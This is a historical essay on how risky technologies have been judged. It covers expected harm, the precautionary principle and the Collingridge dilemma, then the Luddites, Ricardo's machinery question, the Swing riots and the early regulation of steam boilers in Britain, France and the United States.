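# Debates over the risks of powerful technologies, from the steam engine to AI

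## What people mean when they call a technology risky

For about two hundred years people have argued in public over whether new technologies were too dangerous to use, or to use without restrictions. The arguments began with textile machinery and steam engines, and moved on to nuclear weapons and reactors, genetically altered organisms and, most recently, artificial intelligence. People have mostly disagreed about the same few questions: how bad the harm could be, how likely it was, who was entitled to decide, and how much evidence was needed before acting. They have also used the word "risk" in several senses, sometimes within one argument.

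People use the word "dangerous" for things that differ greatly, including in how far their harm can spread. A steam boiler that bursts in a crowded mill may kill dozens of people, but the damage reaches only about as far as the flying iron, and the next day the owners of other boilers can examine the pieces and change their valves. A microbe that passes from person to person has no such limit, because each person infected can infect others. A large nuclear war would also harm people in countries that took no part in it.

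### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. High-pressure steam is a hazard even in a boiler that never fails. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates five common technical senses of "risk": an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and a situation in which the decision-maker knows the probabilities. Lung cancer is a risk in the first sense, smoking is a risk in the second, and the risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life is about 50% in the third. The fourth sense is now standard in professional risk analysis. Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but the word "risk" acquired that meaning through the Reactor Safety Study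 of 1975, an American estimate of nuclear accident rates. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* gives numerical comparisons of nuclear energy with fossil fuels as a typical use.

To avoid confusion, the multiplied quantity has its own name here, expected harm. It is the probability of each outcome times its harm, summed over all the outcomes:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

where p is the probability of an outcome and h is the harm it does, in deaths for example. A 1% chance of 200 deaths, with no deaths otherwise, has an expected harm of two deaths, although exactly two people die in neither outcome. A tail risk is a very unlikely outcome so large that it can dominate this sum. The extreme case is an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

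All of these calculations need probabilities. Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known, "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known, and sometimes "under ignorance" when there is no probabilistic information at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every decision outside textbook cases with dice and coins is made under uncertainty, and treating the probabilities as known is a chosen simplification. That simplification works better for an old type of valve, whose failure rate engineers can get from decades of records, than for a new type, for which they have only an expert's estimate. Once both figures are in a calculation, they look the same. The European Environment Agency, in a chapter on precaution, lists risk, uncertainty and ignorance among the concepts that people define in confusing ways, and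 singles out emerging technologies as a field where knowledge is small relative to ignorance.

### Two technologies with the same expected harm

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Technology A kills an average of five people a year, in separate accidents. Technology B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disaster that kills five million people, and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected harm of five deaths a year.

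Suppose both technologies have been running for fifty years, and A has killed about 250 people. If the accidents are independent, the random variation in that total is roughly the square root of 250, or 16, so we can estimate A's average yearly toll to within about 6%. If A became twice as dangerous, we would see it in the figures within a few years.

B's record is almost certainly blank. The trouble is that it would probably be blank even if the one-in-a-million figure were badly wrong:

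| True yearly chance of disaster | Expected deaths a year | Chance of fifty years without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 61% |

The technology in the last row is ten thousand times as dangerous as the one in the first, but it would still be more likely than not to go fifty years without an event. Someone who began by thinking yearly rates of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 equally plausible should, after fifty such years, put about 49% on the worse rate instead of 50%. As a statistical rule of thumb, n years without an event rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly rates above roughly 3/n. Fifty years therefore rule out only rates above about 6%, and ruling out rates above one in a million by experience alone would take three million years without an event.

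According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, most of the people and even most of the institutions that run complex installations with rare, severe failures will never experience one, so operating experience teaches them little about such failures. Smaller failures in the same system provide evidence that accumulates, but its usefulness depends on whether severe failures start the same way. The historical record is no help in judging the risk of extinction, because anyone alive to consult it would find only years in which it didn't happen.

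Equal expected harm may not make A and B equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected harms are 0.001 and 0.0005 deaths, so anyone who minimises expected deaths has to choose the second. Yet a person might prefer the first because they want to avoid large disasters more than in proportion to their size, and that seems morally reasonable. Two people can therefore agree on every number about A and B and still disagree about which to forbid.

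### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protective measures. Under the standard wording, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" are not to use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. This is narrower than "better safe than sorry" because it applies only to grave threats, covers only cost-effective measures, and does not specify which measure to take.

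The case for acting on inconclusive evidence of harm rests on the difference between reporting an effect that does not exist and missing one that does. Scientists take particular care to avoid the first mistake, and accept that they will sometimes make the second. That policy is sensible for deciding what goes into textbooks but poor for an airline with inconclusive signs of an engine defect, because grounding a sound aircraft delays its passengers, while flying a faulty one may kill everybody on board. Likewise, inconclusive toxicity tests may add nothing to established science and still be a good reason to restrict a chemical.

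The precautionary principle also has stronger versions. *Precautions & nature*, an essay on the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' site, puts the number of definitions at twenty or more, not all compatible. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) made the now-standard objection that such versions lead "in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks. Banning a doubtful medicine, for example, protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Since the ban might also cause harm, a rule that requires proof of safety before any potentially harmful step would block the ban too.

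Sunstein accepts that even a low chance of disaster can justify large spending, which is close to what the Rio text asks for, so his objection applies much more strongly to the Wingspread version. The philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to defend the principle more generally. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes his account, anyone applying the principle must specify the harm, how much must be known about it, and which precaution to take. The same version of the principle must not also rule out that precaution, and cheaper precautions come before more expensive ones. This seems to answer the charge of incoherence, but in practice much of the disagreement is over how to specify the harm, the knowledge required, and the precaution.

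### The Collingridge dilemma

Precaution means acting early, before a technology's effects are known. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change is hard because firms have invested, users have arranged their lives around the technology, and other technologies depend on it. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment.

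Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless, and he proposed remedies. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect them. Since nobody can foresee which decisions will turn out to be mistakes, he wanted decisions to be easy to reverse. He favored keeping several technical options open, keeping fixed costs low, and using many small units instead of a few very large ones, even if this meant losing some economies of scale.

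The standard objection is that regulation has succeeded more often than the dilemma implies. A new technology may cause familiar kinds of harm, such as those from smoke, waste or energy use, and regulators can then foresee much of it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits most of the successes in some forty years of environmental and safety regulation to such cases, and concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but less disabling than the starkest statements of it suggest. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late", which makes the dilemma hard to test against any given case.

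The objection holds only if the damage is gradual and people can repair it or stop it, because regulators usually acted late even in the successful cases. Millions of polluting cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. With something like technology B, the first clear evidence of the harm might be the disaster itself.

### More power, more ambition, more risk

People who warn about a new technology often argue that it must be riskier than earlier ones because it is more powerful. Power here means the size of the effects people can produce with the technology. The argument conflates at least three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

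People who say that more powerful technologies are riskier may mean that each failure does more damage. They may also mean that failures become more common, usually because powerful systems tend to be complicated and complicated systems have more ways to go wrong. Charles Perrow, a sociologist and an opponent of nuclear power, developed a well-known theory that catastrophic accidents are a normal product of complex systems. Applying his theory to powerful technologies requires showing that power and complexity go together. Severity and frequency can also move in opposite directions. If each failure does ten times the damage but failures become a hundred times rarer, expected harm falls by nine-tenths, even though the worst case gets worse.

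The remaining claim is that a technology makes more people able to cause a disaster. This can matter even if the technology never malfunctions. Suppose that each person able to release a dangerous microbe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the rest. With ten such people, the yearly chance of a release is about 1 in 100,000. With 100,000 such people, it is nearly 1 in 10. The assumption that everyone is equally likely to do it is crude, but the risk would still rise with the number of people without it.

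Ambition, a separate matter, is the size of the step from what people have already tried to what they attempt next. The claim is that larger steps leave less chance to learn from small failures. Raising a boiler's pressure a little at a time, for example, will probably cause a leak before an explosion, whereas tripling it at once may not. An ambitious step need not involve a powerful new technology. Collingridge's examples included system-built tower blocks and large irrigation schemes as well as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. In Genus and Stirling's summary, these shared long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which make a mistake slow and expensive to correct. This is close to the ambition claim but not the same, since a project can be very expensive to reverse and still rarely kill anyone.

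### Choosing cases, and judging them afterwards

The debates that follow took place in Britain, Europe and the United States. They were chosen because they cover a range of harms, from machines that threatened livelihoods and boilers that killed people nearby to weapons and organisms whose harm is not confined to one area, and because they left records of what people feared and who disagreed. Most have run long enough for readers to compare the fears with what happened. Because the debates are not a random sample, the share of these alarms that came true is not a good estimate of the chance that the next one will.

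Fame in particular distorts the selection of examples. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein illustrates it with air travel, which worries the public a great deal, and heat waves, which get little attention. The same habit affects history, because people remember spectacular disasters and warnings that now look ridiculous more easily than warnings that led to dull, effective precautions. Hazards that nobody warned about are missing from lists of alarms altogether. Sunstein cites a collection of case studies about governments that reacted too slowly to hazards such as asbestos and sulphur dioxide. Someone who read only that volume would come away in favour of precaution, and a volume of false alarms would have the opposite effect.

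The other difficulty is the temptation to judge a decision in hindsight, by its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge that has to carry one very heavy load and has a 50% chance of collapsing unless someone reinforces it. Nobody does, and the bridge holds. Judged by the outcome alone, the decision was right, but hardly anyone would accept that. The temptation is stronger when the disaster is much less likely, because the people who ignored the hazard will nearly always have been fine.

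## Textile machines and the loss of livelihoods, 1811 to the 1840s

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably fictitious apprentice said to have smashed two stocking frames in 1779, and used it in threatening letters to mill owners. They feared the machines would harm their own wages and trades. The machines worked as their makers intended, so the dispute was about who would lose from their use.

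### What the Luddites broke, and why

The targets differed by region. In Nottinghamshire, knitters attacked the "wide" frames that employers used to make cheap, inferior goods. These men earned their living on knitting frames, so they can hardly have objected to frames in general. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the nap from woollen cloth, attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that did the same job. In Lancashire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms.

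Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, argue that later accounts have greatly exaggerated how much workers feared being replaced by machines. In their reading, the Nottingham men cared more about low wages and working practices, and the Lancashire machines were a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. Only the Yorkshire croppers were clearly determined to slow mechanisation. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". A large strike was hard to organise among small workshops all over the country, but a broken frame cost its owner money at once.

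Many of the demands concerned how employers used the machines. Letter writers in the Midlands appealed to the authority of the Company of Framework Knitters, a recognised body that already negotiated openly with employers. Lancashire weavers had no such institution, and in their letters they were more likely to ask for new laws, such as ones to raise minimum wages and end child labour.

The government sent about 12,000 troops, mostly militia and yeomanry, and in February 1812 it introduced a bill to make frame-breaking a capital crime. According to Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, one member told the Commons that he did not defend the outrages, but that the House should find out whether the bill could stop them before passing it. In the Lords, Lord Holland complained that nobody had enquired into the bill's probable effects, according to a Leeds Mercury article transcribed in Luddite Bicentenary's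 *24th February 1812* (2012). According to Hansard, the peer who moved the second reading said that Parliament could reconsider the law if it proved ineffective.

The poet Byron, whose family seat was in Nottinghamshire, gave his first speech in the Lords against the bill. He granted that the rioters had committed every outrage "short of actual bloodshed", but said he had seen no such wretchedness in the most oppressed provinces of Turkey. The bill passed. That spring four men ambushed and killed William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner. In January 1813 the authorities tried more than sixty men at York, many with no connection to the movement. Thirty went free, and others were sentenced to hanging or transportation. The movement soon faded.

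### Ricardo's machine

Economists were meanwhile arguing over whether machines harm workers as a class, a dispute known as the "machinery question". Sir James Steuart had written in 1767 that machinery would put people out of work only if it arrived very suddenly, and then only temporarily, while the gain in productivity would last. For years David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the next generation, took a similar view. He reasoned that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and demand only doubled, some knitters would lose their jobs, but the owner of the capital that had paid them would use it to hire people to make something else.

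In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* explaining that he had wrongly assumed that total output must rise whenever the income of capitalists and landlords does. He supported the correction with a numerical example.

A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and necessities, which support his workers for a year. During the year they produce necessities worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of that as profit, a 10% return on his capital, and has £13,000 left to employ the same workers again.

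One year he sets half of them to build a machine. It is worth £7,500 when they finish, and the other half have meanwhile produced £7,500 of necessaries. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the necessaries and has £5,500 left for wages. He is no poorer, since £7,000 of buildings, a £7,500 machine and £5,500 of necessaries still make £20,000. His workers are much worse off:

| | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
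| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

With the machine, the smaller workforce has to produce only £7,500 a year, enough to replace the £5,500 of wages and leave the £2,000 profit. Total output has halved, but the capitalist has no reason to care because his profit is unchanged. He also has no reason to build the machine unless it earns him slightly more, and even then he would have 58% less to spend on labour.

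Ricardo concluded that the workers' opinion that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error", but not that anyone should discourage machinery. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear. Real inventions, he argued, come gradually and mostly absorb newly saved capital. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more from the same profit, and those savings would employ people. If a country held machinery back, capital would move abroad and no longer employ anyone at home.

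He expected the new savings to make up the loss "soon" but gave no figure. His example allows a rough estimate. If the capitalist saves a quarter of his profit each year, the savings earn the same 10%, and all of them go into wages, the wage fund takes about 13 years to return to £13,000. If he saves only a tenth, it takes about 32 years, most of a working life.

Ricardo's example depends heavily on the assumption that employers pay wages out of a fixed stock, so whatever they spend on a machine leaves less for workers. An employer who can borrow, or who buys the machine out of new savings, need not cut his wage bill. But Ricardo gave another case that doesn't involve paying for a machine out of wages. If a farmer finds that he can produce more by feeding horses with the food that supports fifty labourers, he will replace the men with horses, and total output can rise while demand for labour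 falls.

The usual reply is that new work makes up for the work lost. Mokyr and colleagues point out that early machines could replace only a limited range of human tasks, and that they increased the need for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created new trades, which the economists of the time largely failed to foresee. The children of displaced handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators. This is a good answer to the fear of permanent mass unemployment, but it leaves out the weavers who lost their own livelihoods.

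### Engels' pause

Later historians have tried to measure how long workers waited to benefit. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the period was ending.

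Allen argues that the new techniques raised the demand for capital, because machines, factories and growing cities all needed it and extra labour was a poor substitute. The profit rate doubled. Capitalists invested part of their larger income, and by about the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with productivity. This is close to the recovery that Ricardo had predicted, except that it took decades. Population growth also contributed to the pause in wage growth, since the pause disappeared when Allen ran his model of the economy without the population increase.

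Historians dispute the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the rise in output per worker as 39% and noted that wages rose 18% when adjusted with Allen's own cost-of-living index. Other historians' wage series show gains of 35% and 46.5%. In the series with the higher gain, by Gregory Clark, wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen had already argued that some of Clark's price data were worse than the data they replaced, and that even Clark's series shows a pause in wage growth.

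Crafts also denies that labour's share of national income fell. That share depends on wages relative to the prices of what the country produces, whereas living standards depend on wages relative to the prices of what workers buy. Britain exported a lot of cotton cloth, and its price was falling quickly. Measured against the prices of British output, wages grew about as fast as productivity, and labour's share rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, at the expense of landowners' rents. If this is right, employers did not simply keep the gains that workers missed, and some of those gains presumably went to foreign customers.

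The dispute matters more for deciding whether the industrial revolution was unfair to workers as a class than for how long they had to wait, because even Clark's 46.5% rise in real wages comes to only about 0.6% a year over sixty years, and Allen's 18% to less than 0.3%. Crafts considers this slow growth a fairly good outcome, since in earlier times population growth as fast as Britain's would have cut real wages by about a quarter. A labourer in the 1820s could not have known that, and would mainly have noticed that he was not much better off than his father.

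### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence on whether the machines themselves drove people to riot comes from farming, because national averages can't show this. In 1830 labourers across southern and eastern England burned barns and broke threshing machines in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". Threshing, which loosens the grain from the husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. With a horse-driven machine, each worker could thresh as much as about five people working by hand, and with a water-driven machine, as much as ten.

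Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to locate threshing machines, and matched them to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a known threshing machine and in 26.1% of parishes with one. This difference could understate the machines' effect, for example if farmers who expected trouble avoided buying them, or overstate it if some other grievance was common in the places that had them.

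To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how restless their labourers were. These parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830, but they had fewer riots during the Swing years. Using this method, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine caused about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the ordinary regression. They attribute much of the gap to missing data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement that mentioned one.

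With a gap that large, it seems safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on its size. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines, but the poor harvest of 1830 may have hit wheat parishes in other ways. Even so, the result counts against the view of Mokyr and colleagues that the Swing rioters were as angry about cheap Irish labour as about machines. It doesn't settle the matter, because there were no adequate data on Irish migration to include.

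Machines were less likely to lead to riots where labourers could leave for other work nearby. In the half of the parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep.

The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The rioters may still have got some of what they wanted, since Mokyr and colleagues call this one of the few cases in which political action slowed mechanisation. The abstract of an earlier working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat this finding, so the finding is weak evidence of how much the resistance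 held back technology.

### Who bore the loss

By the late 19th century most economists had stopped worrying about the machinery question, because living standards were plainly rising. The worry returned in the 1930s. The American labour economist Ewan Clague wrote in 1935 that machines would displace workers faster than industry could reabsorb them, and that in time the surplus of older workers would be "eliminated by age and death". Mokyr and colleagues find that such predictions of widespread technological unemployment were mostly wrong. So was the opposite worry that invention was nearly finished. The physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that the more important fundamental laws of physical science had all been discovered. Mokyr and colleagues add that 19th-century machines could not read, compute or make quick decisions, which matters for modern comparisons between the Luddites and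 critics of AI.

The Luddites were right about their own trades. After 1815 factories wiped out frame knitting and handloom weaving fairly quickly, and the incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. If the Luddites also believed that machinery would impoverish workers in general, they were wrong, but their demands about wages and frames in one trade are weak evidence that they believed this. They did not consider the long-run gain, but a knitter aged forty in 1811 had little reason to, because on Allen's dating he would have been about seventy when wages began to keep up with output.

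An average can easily hide this kind of loss. Suppose ten workers start on equal wages, nine of them gain 20%, and the tenth loses 60%. The average gain is 12%, which matches Allen's headline figure. Expected harm has a similar defect, because it adds up losses without recording who bears them. In 1811, an English worker picked at random had a modest risk of losing a trade to a machine, but a Yorkshire cropper was almost certain to lose his and could foresee it.

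In this example, the nine could each give up a third of their gain and fully compensate the tenth worker. Nobody arranged such compensation for the knitters or the croppers. England had poor relief, which was already under strain by 1830, but displaced workers had no claim on the profits of the machines that replaced them.

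## Exploding steam boilers and the first safety laws

Steam engines drove many of the new machines, and their boilers sometimes burst. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that recorded boiler explosions in Britain killed three people between 1800 and 1809 and 710 between 1860 and 1869. The early figures are almost certainly far too low, and there were many more boilers by the 1860s. But from about 1840 deaths rose faster than the total horsepower of stationary engines, so the spread of steam power probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Many people blamed high-pressure steam.

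### What high pressure gained and what it risked

James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton dominated the British engine trade until their patent expired in 1800. The steam in their engines served mainly to create a vacuum, according to Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history. Steam filled the cylinder and then condensed, and the pressure on the other side of the piston pushed the piston into the partly empty space. Atmospheric pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch, so an engine of this kind could not get much more force than that from each square inch of piston, and a stronger engine needed a wider piston. Steam at 50 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure gives the same force on less than a third of the area, and the engine can let the used steam escape instead of condensing it. Such an engine is small enough for a boat or a locomotive, and high pressure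 also saved coal.

The danger comes mostly from the hot water in the boiler. In the open air, water boils at 100°C, but at 110 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure it stays liquid up to about 173°C. If the shell splits, the pressure drops and about 14% of the water turns to steam almost immediately. Steam takes up some 1,600 times as much room as water, so each gallon of water in the boiler produces more than 200 gallons of steam. At 10 pounds, about the most that 18th-century boilers carried, only 3% of the water would turn to steam. Raising the pressure in a given boiler therefore makes a burst both more likely and more violent.

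Watt thought high-pressure steam too dangerous to use. He also made his living from low-pressure engines. *High Pressure, Part 2* (2022) notes that many people in Cornwall, where the mines depended on steam pumps, regarded him and Boulton as greedy monopolists. The Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick built small cylindrical boilers for pressures above 30 pounds. Oliver Evans promoted high-pressure engines in the United States, where they later became standard on the Mississippi and its tributaries.

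A boiler explosion at Greenwich on 8 September 1803 seemed to confirm the public's distrust. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) reprints an account by the historian Richard Hills, in which the boy who normally worked the engine had gone to catch eels and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Ignorance and misuse remained common for decades. Some users put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, and one factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

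Supporters of high pressure could therefore blame the operators. Thomas Lean, who inspected engines for most of the Cornish mines, told a parliamentary committee that he saw no danger in high-pressure engines, because their makers generally used proportionately stronger materials. Some American evidence supported him. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that before 1832 low-pressure steamboat boilers had injured more people in the United States than high-pressure ones. It gives no rates for the two types, so this doesn't show which was safer.

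### Rival theories and the Franklin Institute's tests

Engineers also disagreed about what happened inside a boiler before it burst. The obvious explanations were weak metal and too much pressure. Steamboat crews knew that explosions often followed low water, but they didn't know why. In one theory, the water decomposed into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. In another, fresh water pumped into a boiler full of overheated steam flashed into vapour and burst the shell. The disagreement mattered in practice because a safety valve would do little against exploding hydrogen, and an engineer who believed the flashing theory would be afraid to pump in water just when his boiler needed it.

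The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began to investigate boiler explosions in 1830. It lacked money for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires instead. Meanwhile, an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis had killed about 60 people, and Congress had asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on boiler accidents. Ingham read about the Institute's work in a newspaper and offered to pay. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache listed the experiments he wanted, at a cost of about $1,500, and Ingham agreed. This was the first time the federal government had paid for private research.

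Bache's team built a small glass boiler with brass ends, in which they could compare the true water level with the gauge reading, and a larger iron one set in a brick furnace. When they injected water into hot, unsaturated steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. They also showed that water did not decompose inside the boiler. Many western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion, so the team took boilers to an abandoned quarry and raised the pressure gradually. The boilers burst, and the slow increase proved just as destructive as a sudden one.

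Low water was still dangerous, because heat weakened any metal that the water no longer covered. A second group, under Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how strong iron and copper remained at high temperatures. The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, and confirmed that negligent or incompetent engineers had caused many explosions.

The findings spread slowly. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. As late as 1872, according to the heating-history page *Boiler Explosions*, a trade magazine refuted a theory that "explosive electricity" burst boilers.

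### Britain inquires and France legislates

In 1817, while people still disagreed about why boilers exploded, a select committee of the House of Commons recommended that passenger steamboats have their boilers inspected. It also recommended that each boiler have two safety valves and be made of wrought iron instead of cast iron. The government had no engineers to carry out inspections, and Parliament did not enact the proposals.

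France acted six years later, before any boiler had exploded there. Fressoz explains in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that the Minister of the Interior had heard of explosions abroad and first decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes, which effectively banned them from cities. Manufacturers objected, and in 1823 a commission that included the scientists Laplace and Ampère proposed a compromise. Each boiler would have a safety valve out of the workers' reach and two plates of an alloy that melted at the temperature corresponding to the maximum pressure. Government mining engineers would check every boiler once a year.

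In 1828 the government added a formula for the thickness of the boiler wall:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

where t is the minimum thickness, d the boiler's diameter and n the working pressure in atmospheres. The figures make sense with t in millimetres and d in centimetres. A boiler one metre across needed walls of 4.8 mm at two atmospheres and 10.2 mm at five. The strain on a cylindrical shell grows with both its diameter and the pressure difference across it, and the formula followed this, with a fixed 3 mm added. The French built in a safety factor of ten, meaning that in theory a boiler could hold ten times its working pressure. This was an early relative of what later debates call a scale threshold, a rule that demands more safety above a fixed size.

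The contrast with Britain fits the Collingridge dilemma fairly well. France had about two hundred steam engines in the early 1820s, whereas Britain had thousands, and imposing a standard on all of them would have been impractical. But acting early did not keep French boilers safer than British ones, and by the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 exploded each year in both countries. The French engineers inspected boilers from the outside only once a year and mostly checked that the required devices were present, while many boilers failed from wear.

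Some of the safety devices also caused trouble. The Franklin Institute found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy in the melting plates, making the plates unreliable. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to lock up the second safety valve as the rules required, because nobody could check whether a locked valve was sticking.

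### The American steamboat Acts

The US Congress considered outlawing high-pressure boilers after an explosion in New York harbour in 1824, but did not do so. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but each law applied only within its own state. An 1832 bill for federal inspections failed. Congress passed the first federal safety law after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people.

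The 1838 Act required boiler inspections twice a year but gave the inspectors no criteria. Inspectors' only income was the $5 fee that boat owners paid for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

A second Act, in 1852, created the federal Steamboat Inspection Service. Its inspectors had to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could never exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Because water hardly compresses, a cold boiler that fails this test leaks or splits without exploding violently. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Boilers had to have an adequate water supply, plates stamped according to quality, and a safety valve in a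 locked case. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven steamboat explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. That is hard to reconcile with data from Langlois and colleagues, which imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The larger figure may include deaths from fires and collisions, or it may be wrong.

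### How much the 1852 Act achieved

Langlois and colleagues combined lists of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. Their yearly rates give roughly these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–38 | 90 | 940 | 25 | 265 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,560 | 9 | 92 |
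| 1853–60 | 47 | 580 | 2.3 | 28 |

Explosions became much rarer per mile travelled under both Acts, but they had been getting rarer before either. To separate the Acts' effects from this trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. They found no significant effect of the 1838 Act, but after 1852 the explosion rate dropped to about a third of what the other factors predicted. They found no significant drop when they pretended that the 1852 Act had come in 1848 or 1850, which makes it less likely that the 1852 result merely reflected the general trend.

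They also projected the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the Act. At actual traffic levels, the projection gives about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. In 1853 there were 77% fewer explosions than projected, and in 1860 there were 42% fewer. If the projection is right, the law to some extent brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

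I would not rely heavily on the exact figures, which come from eight years of data after the Act. Other improvements also arrived at about the same time. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. In the years just before 1852, many boats adopted a separate pump that worked while they were docked. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends also came into use. But boats adopted these devices gradually, which does not easily explain a sudden drop in 1853.

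Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their results offer little support for this. If the wide circulation of the Franklin Institute's findings in 1849 had been decisive, one would expect a clearer drop from 1850. The research may still have helped indirectly, since it influenced Congress.

Steamboats became more powerful throughout this period, but explosions did not become more frequent. The average number of deaths per explosion rose from about 10 before 1852 to 12 afterwards, perhaps because the boats carried more passengers.

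### Property, expertise and cost

Opponents of regulation often appealed to property rights. Steamboat owners told Ingham's investigators that explosions were none of the government's business, and British manufacturers objected to officials entering their factories. Opponents also argued that owners already had good reason to be careful, because an explosion destroyed expensive equipment.

Owners paid for only part of the damage, which weakened this argument. Under British law, an injured worker could not recover damages from his employer if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident. Coroners' juries, who rarely understood boilers, usually returned verdicts of accidental death. One boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

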